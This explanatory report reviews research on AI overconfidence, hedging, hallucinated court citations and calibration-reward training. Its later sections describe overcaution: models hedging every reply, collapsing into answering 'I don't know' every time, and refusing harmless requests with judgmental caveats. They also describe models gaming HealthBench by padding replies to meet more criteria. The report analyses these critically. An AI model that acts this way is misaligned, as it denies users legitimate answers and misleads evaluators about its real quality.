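Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists, but only GPT-5.2 was less overconfident. Both can be true because the economists were sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. Economists with moderate confidence matched the most common vote more often than the most confident economists did.

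Gürdal and Torul's measure, as they acknowledge, mixes up correctness with agreement, so it doesn't show that most models know their limits better than economists do. An economist who is 90% sure that a tariff will raise prices is estimating the tariff's effect, not the chance that her colleagues agree with her. If she holds a minority view, she counts as wrong even if she later turns out to be right. The measure probably favours models, because they learn from text in which mainstream views are common.

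The economists gave no opinion in 17.9% of cases, an option the models did not have. When they did give an opinion, they chose "uncertain" about 26% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the average model. The models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "uncertain" for 33% of the statements, more often than the economists, and Grok 4.1 did so for 0.7%.

The models' verdicts were often milder than the economists'. The models almost never chose "strongly agree" (0.1% of responses, against 13.1% for the economists), but the models' average stated confidence was higher, at 7.5 out of 10 against 5.8. A reader could therefore think the models cautious or incautious, depending on whether they looked at the verdicts or the confidence figures.

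The models matched the economists less often on statements that divided the profession. This is partly due to the scoring, since the economists' most common vote is harder for anyone to match when it is only slightly more common than the alternatives. Whether models lower their confidence on these statements matters more, and the models again differed. For each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes on a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 25 percentage points and Grok 4.1's by only 7.

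### What surrounds an expert's answer

Human experts often work with safeguards that catch their mistakes even when they are confident. Schneier and Sanders point out that hospital staff write on the limb before an operation so that the surgeon cuts the right one, and count the instruments afterwards. Courts have appeals, and bookkeepers enter every sum twice. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question at home has none of these safeguards, even if the chatbot is as well calibrated as a doctor.

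Referral is less automatic, because the doctor must first suspect that she needs help. Meyer and colleagues asked the doctors in their study what further resources they would want for each case. The more confident doctors asked for fewer tests. On the harder cases, doctors asked for more reference materials, but CRICO reports that they did not generally ask for more tests or consultations. Overconfidence can therefore remove a safeguard for a doctor's patients, much as it does for a chatbot's users.

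Experts also show doubt without meaning to. Oppenheimer says in Bittel's article that a listener may notice a furrowed brow or a slow answer, and that an AI gives fewer such cues. This difference comes from how the answer is delivered, and it largely disappears when the expert answers by email.

None of these studies tested whether reputation and liability make experts more careful. They might, since a doctor who is often wrong may lose patients or face a lawsuit, while a chatbot faces neither. But overconfidence can also help an expert's reputation. CRICO notes that a confident doctor reassures worried patients, so one who admits doubt may seem less competent than one who hides it.

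A second opinion is also less informative when it comes from another model than when it comes from another human expert. Gürdal and Torul found that two models gave the same verdict on 69% of the statements on average, while two economists agreed on only 39%. About half of that gap arises because the models mostly used fewer of the five possible verdicts, so two verdicts picked at random from their overall mix would match about 44% of the time, compared with 28% for the economists' mix. The rest suggests that models from different companies share many views, and presumably some mistakes. A user who checks one chatbot's answer with another may become more confident when the two agree, even if both are wrong for the same reason.

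## What do confident answers do to the people who rely on them?

People tend to accept a chatbot's answer whether or not it is right, and a confident answer makes them surer of themselves. Whether this helps or harms them overall depends on how often the chatbot is right and whether anyone checks its answers.

### When an answer is always available

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

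In the first experiment, participants queried the model live. In the others, they saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

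| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
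| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The best-known result comes from the second experiment, where "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, the largest drop in the five experiments. Across the last three experiments, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. Participants rated their confidence only in the third experiment, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their average rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it, or 38 and 74 when money was at stake.

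Without money at stake, participants did about as well as if they had copied the AI every time. By the researchers' scoring key, one of the 18 stored answers was acceptable (that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green), and another was half right (white uniforms, but with blue trim instead of red). Someone who always copied the AI would have scored between 6% and 11%.

The researchers picked questions that the model gets wrong, so the drop in accuracy isn't an estimate of the harm that chatbots do in everyday use. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the other five. Participants would probably have scored higher with one of those models than they did alone.

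The fall in "I don't know" responses may apply more widely, but it is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, since the AI's advice was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way of knowing that, and a plausible answer from a tool the experimenters provided gave them some reason to stop saying "I don't know". The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know", so part of the fall may come from bored participants who copied the AI's answer instead of skipping the question.

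The payments are a partial check on this, because they made careless copying expensive. In the fourth experiment, participants with access to AI consulted it a little less when money was at stake, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3. Those with money at stake still got 76% of the questions wrong, with 16% right and 8% declined. They lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without AI.

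Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, found a similar effect in an experiment where the AI was sometimes right. They secretly varied whether its answers were right, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. These people accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

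### What people read into an explanation

Chatbots usually explain their answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people are bad at using these explanations to judge whether an answer is right. In the study, 122 Americans read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

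The participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance (0.5). The models' token probabilities, which the participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 29 points both for participants who rated themselves knowledgeable and for those who did not, though self-ratings are a poor substitute for testing experts.

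Part of the overestimate comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the multiple-choice questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Someone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overrated them. But the choice of questions doesn't easily explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a mix of sure and unsure answers should make them easier to tell apart.

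In a second set of experiments, 179 other participants saw explanations that differed in two ways. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Both differences affected people's trust:

- The surer the wording, the more likely people thought the answer was to be right.
- Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, raised trust above short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones raised it above a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."
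- The extra length did not help people to spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers varied the wording regardless of how sure the model was. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example where the model had a low token probability and wrote "not sure". In those ratings, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

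Even so, the participants' own answers did not improve. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to correct it, so a hedge can improve decisions only if the reader already knows a better answer or looks for one.

### Which hedges change what people do

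Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, let people look. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer, and allowed them to use any source. Three groups saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that exactly half the answers were wrong. In one group none of the answers had a hedge. In another, half began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group had no AI. These are the researchers' statistical estimates:

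| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Right | Searched the web themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% | 19% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 27% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 23% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 93% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", made people significantly more accurate than no hedges. Impersonal ones, such as "it's not clear", had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge was not itself significant, so the result doesn't show that only first-person hedges work, though people often read it that way.

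The impersonal hedge appeared to reduce agreement with individual answers more than the first-person hedge did. People in the impersonal group agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers and 71% of the hedged ones, compared with 80% and 73% in the first-person group. The first-person group did better partly because it was 74% accurate on answers without a hedge, compared with 64% for the group that saw no hedges at all. A likely explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while "it's not clear" made them doubt only that answer. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, which fits this explanation.

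People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no hedges. Developers who want customers to return therefore have a reason not to adopt the hedge that helped users most.

Hedges have a much stronger effect when nothing else accompanies them. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. But participants in the medical experiment went along with over 70% of hedged answers, perhaps because a full explanation with links followed the hedge, which would fit the finding that longer explanations raise trust.

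These experiments used the chatbots of 2022 to 2024, and people may have learned since then how far to trust them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays that marked uncertainty for single tokens, for relations or for the whole output. People's confidence in the model's answers averaged between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in every group, with no significant difference. All the groups were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but the level of detail in the display made no clear difference to how well people told them apart.

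### Who checks the answer?

The largest difference in the medical experiment was in how often people searched for themselves. Participants based 93% of their answers at least partly on their own web search when they had no AI, but only 19% when they had an AI that didn't hedge. First-person hedges prompted some checking, since people searched for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

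People may also overstate how much they check. Participants said they had relied on reading the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but the software recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people counted reading the titles of the links. One participant reported assuming that the AI's answer was right if a title agreed with it. Surveys that ask people how often they verify a chatbot's answers probably have the same weakness, so their figures should be read as upper limits.

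People have good reasons for checking so little. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't recognize a wrong one by reading it. They could look up every statement, but then the chatbot would save them little work. To save time they need to know which statements to check, and they can't tell that from an answer that sounds equally confident throughout.

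Suppose an answer contains 20 factual statements, one of them false. A reader who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding the error. To be certain of finding it, she may have to check all 20, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes each. If the model had marked the three statements it was least sure of, and the false one was among them, she could have found it within six minutes.

Giving people a way to check an answer alongside it seems to help. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people rated the accuracy of answers that were genuine or contained major or minor hallucinations. They were most confident in their ratings of genuine answers and least confident when the hallucination was minor. These differences in confidence were larger for people who had web search results than for the control group.

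### Invented cases in court filings

Most errors that people pick up from chatbots leave no public record. Court filings are an exception, because opposing lawyers and the judge can look up the cited cases, and the judge may write a decision about any that don't exist. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when a judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

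Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of such decisions from around the world, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which AI produced false content, usually fake citations, and a court dealt with it in more than a passing remark. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

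The number of American entries involving lawyers has risen quickly:

| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

This doesn't mean that chatbots invent more cases than they used to, because more lawyers use AI, and judges and opponents now know what to look for. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without such problems, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Not every entry led to a punishment. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction. Among entries with a financial penalty or award of costs, the median was $3,000. The model is usually unknown, but ChatGPT is named most often, and products made for lawyers also appear.

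An invented citation, like a guessed birthday, looks exactly like a real one because its names, date, volume and page leave no natural place to write "probably".

The European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), a press release of 18 November, describes a recent example. The lawyer had used AI to draft her observations in a case and admitted that she had not checked the citations sufficiently. The judges found three kinds of error:

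- cases that did not exist
- invented paragraphs in real judgments
- real judgments that were irrelevant to her argument, or plainly contradicted it

She called these "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". The judges replied that she had not checked some of the references, and that a quick look at the court's public database would have exposed many of the errors. The court's president barred her from representing or assisting anyone before the court for two years.

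Unlike a patient at home, this lawyer had the training to judge the answers, a searchable database of the originals and a professional duty to use it. So people can fail to check even when checking is easy and they could lose their jobs over a mistake. Clients can also suffer the consequences. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony for a filing.

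Nonexistent cases are also the easiest errors to catch. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. Someone still has to read the case carefully to tell whether it supports the argument. Citing a real judgment for more than the judges decided is an overstatement, like a summary that turns one trial's result into general advice. The list of court decisions probably misses many of these overstatements, because a busy judge or opponent may stop checking after finding that the case exists.

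### The cost of ignoring good answers

The same experiments that show people accepting wrong answers also show what they gain from right ones. Kim and colleagues looked separately at the four medical questions that the AI got right and the four that it got wrong:

| | Right, without AI | Right, with AI (no hedges) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | +10.6 points |
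| AI's answer was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | −31.7 points |

A wrong answer did about three times as much harm as a right one did good, because people who searched the web for themselves already did fairly well. If a is the share of questions that the AI gets right, the average change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, is

10.6a − 31.7(1 − a).

This is zero when a is about 0.75, so on these figures people gain from an AI that answers more than about three-quarters of such questions correctly, and lose from one that does worse. If the AI were right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about 6 points. This is only a rough guide, since it assumes that people would rely on a better AI to the same extent. The threshold would also be lower for people who can't search well or wouldn't bother to.

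Other experiments have found gains even from imperfect models. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. Those who searched with a language model decided faster than those who used a conventional search engine, and their decisions were often, though not always, as good. In the last comparison, the model was likely to give wrong measurements. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, seeing a model's answer made people more accurate but also more overconfident.

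However, using an AI does not always save time. In the medical experiment, people with the AI took an average of 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.6 for people without it.

People can also trust AI too little. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people used the advice of seven artificial advisers less than they could have. Earlier research on advice from other people found much the same. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, although averaging that view with their own would serve them better.

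This is hard to reconcile with participants copying nearly every answer about films. People who have already formed an estimate may hold on to it, while most of those asked about a minor detail in a film had no answer in mind. That can't fully explain the difference, because some participants must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

People can also make mistakes by trusting an AI too little, and simple warnings can add to these mistakes. In the medical experiment, hedges appeared at random on both right and wrong answers. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. The hedge improved overall accuracy only because the AI was wrong so often. By the same calculation as before, hedging every answer would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the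 time.

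## What makes models admit uncertainty, and what does it cost?

Models state their uncertainty more accurately when training rewards them for it, and in one well-documented experiment this training barely reduced their accuracy. But a model that withholds doubtful answers also withholds some right ones, so the value of caution depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Users can't retrain a model, but they can give it web search or ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Studies have measured benefits from both.

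### Rewarding an honest confidence figure

Developers usually train a reasoning model by giving it one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a second term based on the Brier score. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, works like this:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
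2. It writes a short analysis of how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence, q, between 0 and 1.
3. A program checks the answer. The outcome, o, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The model earns the outcome minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome: reward = o − (q − o)².
5. Training then makes the kinds of output that earned more reward more likely.

Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns at different levels of stated confidence.

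| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

For example, if an answer has a 30% chance of being correct and the model states 90% confidence, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27. Under the usual reward, the same answer gets 0.3 on average whatever confidence the model states, so training does not favor stating 30% over 90%.

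If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward works out at

p² − (q − p)².

The second term disappears only when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so stating that chance always gives the highest average score. The first term grows with the chance of being right, so the model also gains by finding a better answer. If more reasoning raises the chance from 30% to 50%, the best possible average rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Needless doubt also lowers the score. A model that is 95% likely to be right but states 50% averages 0.70 instead of 0.90.

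The logarithmic score, another standard measure of confidence, would not have worked for Damani and colleagues in place of the Brier score, because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would have scored 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty can never exceed 1. Rewarding calibration alone, with no point for a right answer, would again give the absurd answer the higher score.

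### Results on accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tried it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other tests of facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

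| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Usual rewards | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Calibration rewards | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

With the usual rewards, the model must have stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer, because its accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on both HotpotQA and the other tests. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). Calibration rewards raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests.

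This is a clear improvement, but the figures are still not very informative about individual answers. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the score of about 0.235 it would have received by stating its overall accuracy of 62% for every answer.

MIT's article on the work, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports that the method cut calibration error by up to 90% with no loss of accuracy. The 90% applies to the kind of question the model trained on. On unfamiliar tests the error fell by a little over half, to 21 points, which is still large. Isha Puri, one of the lead researchers, says in the article that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. This was true on the six unfamiliar tests, where ordinary training raised the error from 40 to 46 points. On HotpotQA, ordinary training reduced the error, but only because more of the answers were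 right.

A second experiment, in mathematics, gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.7% with calibration rewards and 72.9% with the usual ones, while calibration error was 10 points rather than 26. On unfamiliar tests, accuracy was 1.6 points lower with calibration rewards than with the usual ones, and calibration error was 25 points rather than 49. The researchers also tried a variant that first showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tests was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the usual rewards. They suspect that the examples overwrote some of what the model had learned before.

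A developer could also leave the model unchanged and train a second one to predict when the first is right. In mathematics this worked at least as well, with the same calibration error and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). But it requires running two large models and did worse on unfamiliar tests.

The calibration reward matters much more than the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the model with the usual training to write such an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with calibration rewards had an error of only 9 points even when it skipped the analysis. Skipping it also saved computing time, since the model produced 113 tokens per answer instead of 249. The model with the usual training produced 92.

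These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters and questions with short, checkable answers. Even after the training, the model's stated confidence was sometimes high for two contradictory answers.

### From a confidence figure to "I don't know"

Calibration rewards train a model to give a confidence level with its answers, not to abstain. If those levels are reliable, though, abstention needs no further training. A pharmacy could have its software hide any answer below 95% confidence, and a quiz app could show every answer. The penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests instead sets the cut-off first and leaves the model to decide whether to answer.

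Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, with several models and question sets, that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. To see why, suppose that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than r only when p is above (1 + r)/2. The model should therefore answer only above that cut-off, which is 50% when r is 0 and 75% when r is 0.5.

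If r is too high, the model may learn to abstain every time. This is difficult to reverse because many training methods compare several attempts at the same question. When every attempt is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the comparison doesn't show what to improve. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) covers this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

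### What developers say about their 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason, but the section on hallucinations does not mention any change in training or report how often the models declined to answer. For the test, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and had its new models answer instead. A model could improve on this test by knowing more, checking its work or declining to answer. If some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.6 Sol's own, the comparison also favours any newer model that makes different mistakes.

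Press reports have made such figures harder to interpret. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's own tests, and treats 16.7% as the lowest error rate businesses should expect in practice. The figures probably come from the section on user-flagged conversations in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If so, Blake should have treated 16.7% as a high estimate rather than a minimum, because OpenAI expects error rates on those conversations to be much higher than in everyday use.

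OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, since OpenAI also says there that Astra is three times less likely to make such claims. On questions about the world, Artificial Analysis gave Astra a hallucination rate of 51%.

OpenAI's most direct evidence that Astra admits its limits comes from a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that the tool was broken.

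The evidence about Google's model comes from outside testing. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Argon as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that it had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old AA-Omniscience questions, the lowest of any leading model. Its current rate is 4% on the new questions, but the change of questions or a later version of the model may account for part of the difference.

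Argon also answered 50% of the questions correctly, 5 percentage points less than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon may have left some questions unanswered that it would have guessed correctly, but it may also have less knowledge of these subjects.

Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should express no more confidence than it has. The hallucination rate of the company's models still rose over the summer of 2026, so a written principle is not enough to make a model abstain.

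### How much harm must a wrong answer do?

Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and 12% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious. Its hallucination rate of 4.2% is the lowest among models that get at least 45% right, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). At that rate, a model that got 48% right would give wrong answers to 4.2% of the other 52%, or about 2% of all questions.

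To choose between two such models, count each right answer as 1, each abstention as 0 and each wrong answer as a loss of c:

value per 100 questions = right answers − c × wrong answers.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | 79 right, 12 wrong | 48 right, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 48 |
| 1 | 67 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 42 |
| 10 | −41 | 28 |
| 50 | −521 | −52 |

The two models' scores are equal when 79 − 12c = 48 − 2c, which gives c = 3.1. The cautious model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The bolder model gives 41 more answers, of which 31 are right, so it is better for anyone who would accept extra answers with about a 75% chance of being right.

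The result depends heavily on how many questions the cautious model answers correctly. If it got 65% right, close to the most either Gemini model could have achieved, it would be wrong on about 1.5% of questions and would be the better choice whenever c was above 1.3.

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer usually scores the same as a blank, so c is 0 and the bolder model is better. For a nurse asking about a drug dose, a right answer saves a few minutes with a reference book, but a wrong one could poison a patient, so c might be 50 or far more. The bolder model is worse than no model once c exceeds 6.6, and the cautious one once c exceeds 24. At 50, the cautious model is less dangerous, but both have negative value, so the nurse would do better to use the reference book.

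The calculation assumes that an abstention does the user no harm. That is roughly true when the user can look elsewhere, but not in an emergency or when the next source is worse. The rates also come from difficult questions that the models answered from memory, so they would be different for questions about common drugs or for models with web access.

At the end of September, caution made almost no difference to the overall score on this test. Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of the questions right and about 8% wrong, for a net score of 42. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and about 20% wrong, for a net score of 43. Argon was therefore the better choice for anyone who minded a wrong answer slightly more than they valued a right one.

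### What users can do now

A user can ask any chatbot how confident it is, but how much this helps depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence figures were informative on a private test, while some other models' were useless. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty first helps only slightly. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, that instruction cut the calibration error on unfamiliar tests from 46 points to 39. Presenting the answer as the user's own before asking for a rating has a larger measured effect.

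Web search has the largest measured benefit for factual questions. In 2025 OpenAI measured the error rates of several GPT-5 models and their predecessors on three tests of factual accuracy. On the hardest, FActScore, which checks the facts in short biographies, the lowest error rate was 3.7% without web browsing and 1.0% with it. The highest fell from 37.7% to 5.7%, although those figures may come from different models. On the other two tests, the best models made errors only about 1% to 2% of the time without browsing, so they had little room to improve.

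A chatbot that searches can still find the English rule and give it to a reader in Scotland. Users should also check that the chatbot searched, for example by looking for links in the reply.

Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. Averaged across seven tests, accuracy rose with the number of attempts, and it rose further when they weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence. Having the model reassess the same answer several times and averaging the results improved calibration only modestly.

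Users can do the simplest version of this by asking the question again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its first reply. Conflicting answers are a clear warning, but matching answers can still be wrong. Qwen2.5-72B gave the same wrong word in all 21 attempts.

A user can also check a model's confidence by asking for its three most likely answers with a probability for each. If only one can be right, the probabilities should not add up to more than 100%. If a model gives 80% to one date and 70% to another, its figures are unreliable. In the MIT experiment, the totals stayed close to 100% on the kind of question the model had trained on, but went above it on unfamiliar ones.

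Telling a chatbot to say "I don't know" when unsure is easy but unreliable. The AA-Omniscience test includes this instruction, but in November 2025 almost every model still guessed most of the time. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing agency, in which a single instruction to flag uncertainty cut hallucinations by 26.9%. The article does not describe the questions, the models or how the agency counted hallucinations, so the figure is not a sound basis for advice.

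Businesses that build their own chatbots are often told to train a general model further on documents from their industry. Blake calls this one of the more reliable methods, but also says that no independent study has measured how much it reduces errors on average across industries. A business should therefore compare the general model with the further-trained one on its own questions before paying for the training.

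### When a model hedges everything

A chatbot can also err by attaching a disclaimer to every reply. Such a disclaimer tells the reader nothing about which answers to doubt. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right:

- If it hedges none of them, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, as far as the reader can tell.
- If it hedges all of them, each answer still has an 80% chance.
- If it hedges 25, of which 15 are wrong, the hedged answers are right 40% of the time and the other 75 are right 93% of the time.

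A hedge helps the reader decide what to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

A blanket disclaimer can still change how people behave, because it may make them trust the whole system less. That helps people who trust it too much but harms those who already trust it about the right amount. People may also stop noticing warnings that never change, though the experiments described here were too short to test this.

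Refusing to answer can be just as unhelpful as overconfidence. A penalty for wrong answers can't by itself stop a model from declining every question, because a model that never answers is never penalized. The calibration reward discourages both extremes, because a correct answer given with high confidence earns the most.

OpenAI's tests indicate that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats, and that it handles harmful requests more safely. These caveats mostly concern sensitive subjects rather than gaps in knowledge, so a model that no longer adds judgmental caveats about alcohol may still give the strength of a particular beer without noting that the figure is a guess.

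Some tests may encourage padding. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, grades each reply against a list of criteria, and OpenAI acknowledges that longer replies have more chances to meet them. A standard line about seeing a doctor could raise the score even where it adds nothing. In the version aimed at clinicians, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. GPT-6 Astra gave shorter replies, and its score fell less, from 68.2 to 64.7.

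### Exaggerated findings need a different remedy

The methods above deal with answers that are either right or wrong, but a summary that exaggerates a study often contains no false statement. When a chatbot changes "was safe in these patients" to "is a safe treatment", a program that compares short answers with a key can't detect the exaggeration. A model could be perfectly calibrated on exam questions and still overgeneralize the results of every trial it summarized. Web search may not help either, because the chatbot can exaggerate the pages it finds.

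The best-measured remedy is a lower temperature setting. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of summaries, it made broad conclusions much rarer, whereas asking for accuracy made them more common. Businesses that use a model through its programming interface can often change the temperature, but most users of chatbot apps can't. The choice of model also made a large difference, but developers have since replaced the models in that study, so a buyer today would have to repeat the comparison with current ones.

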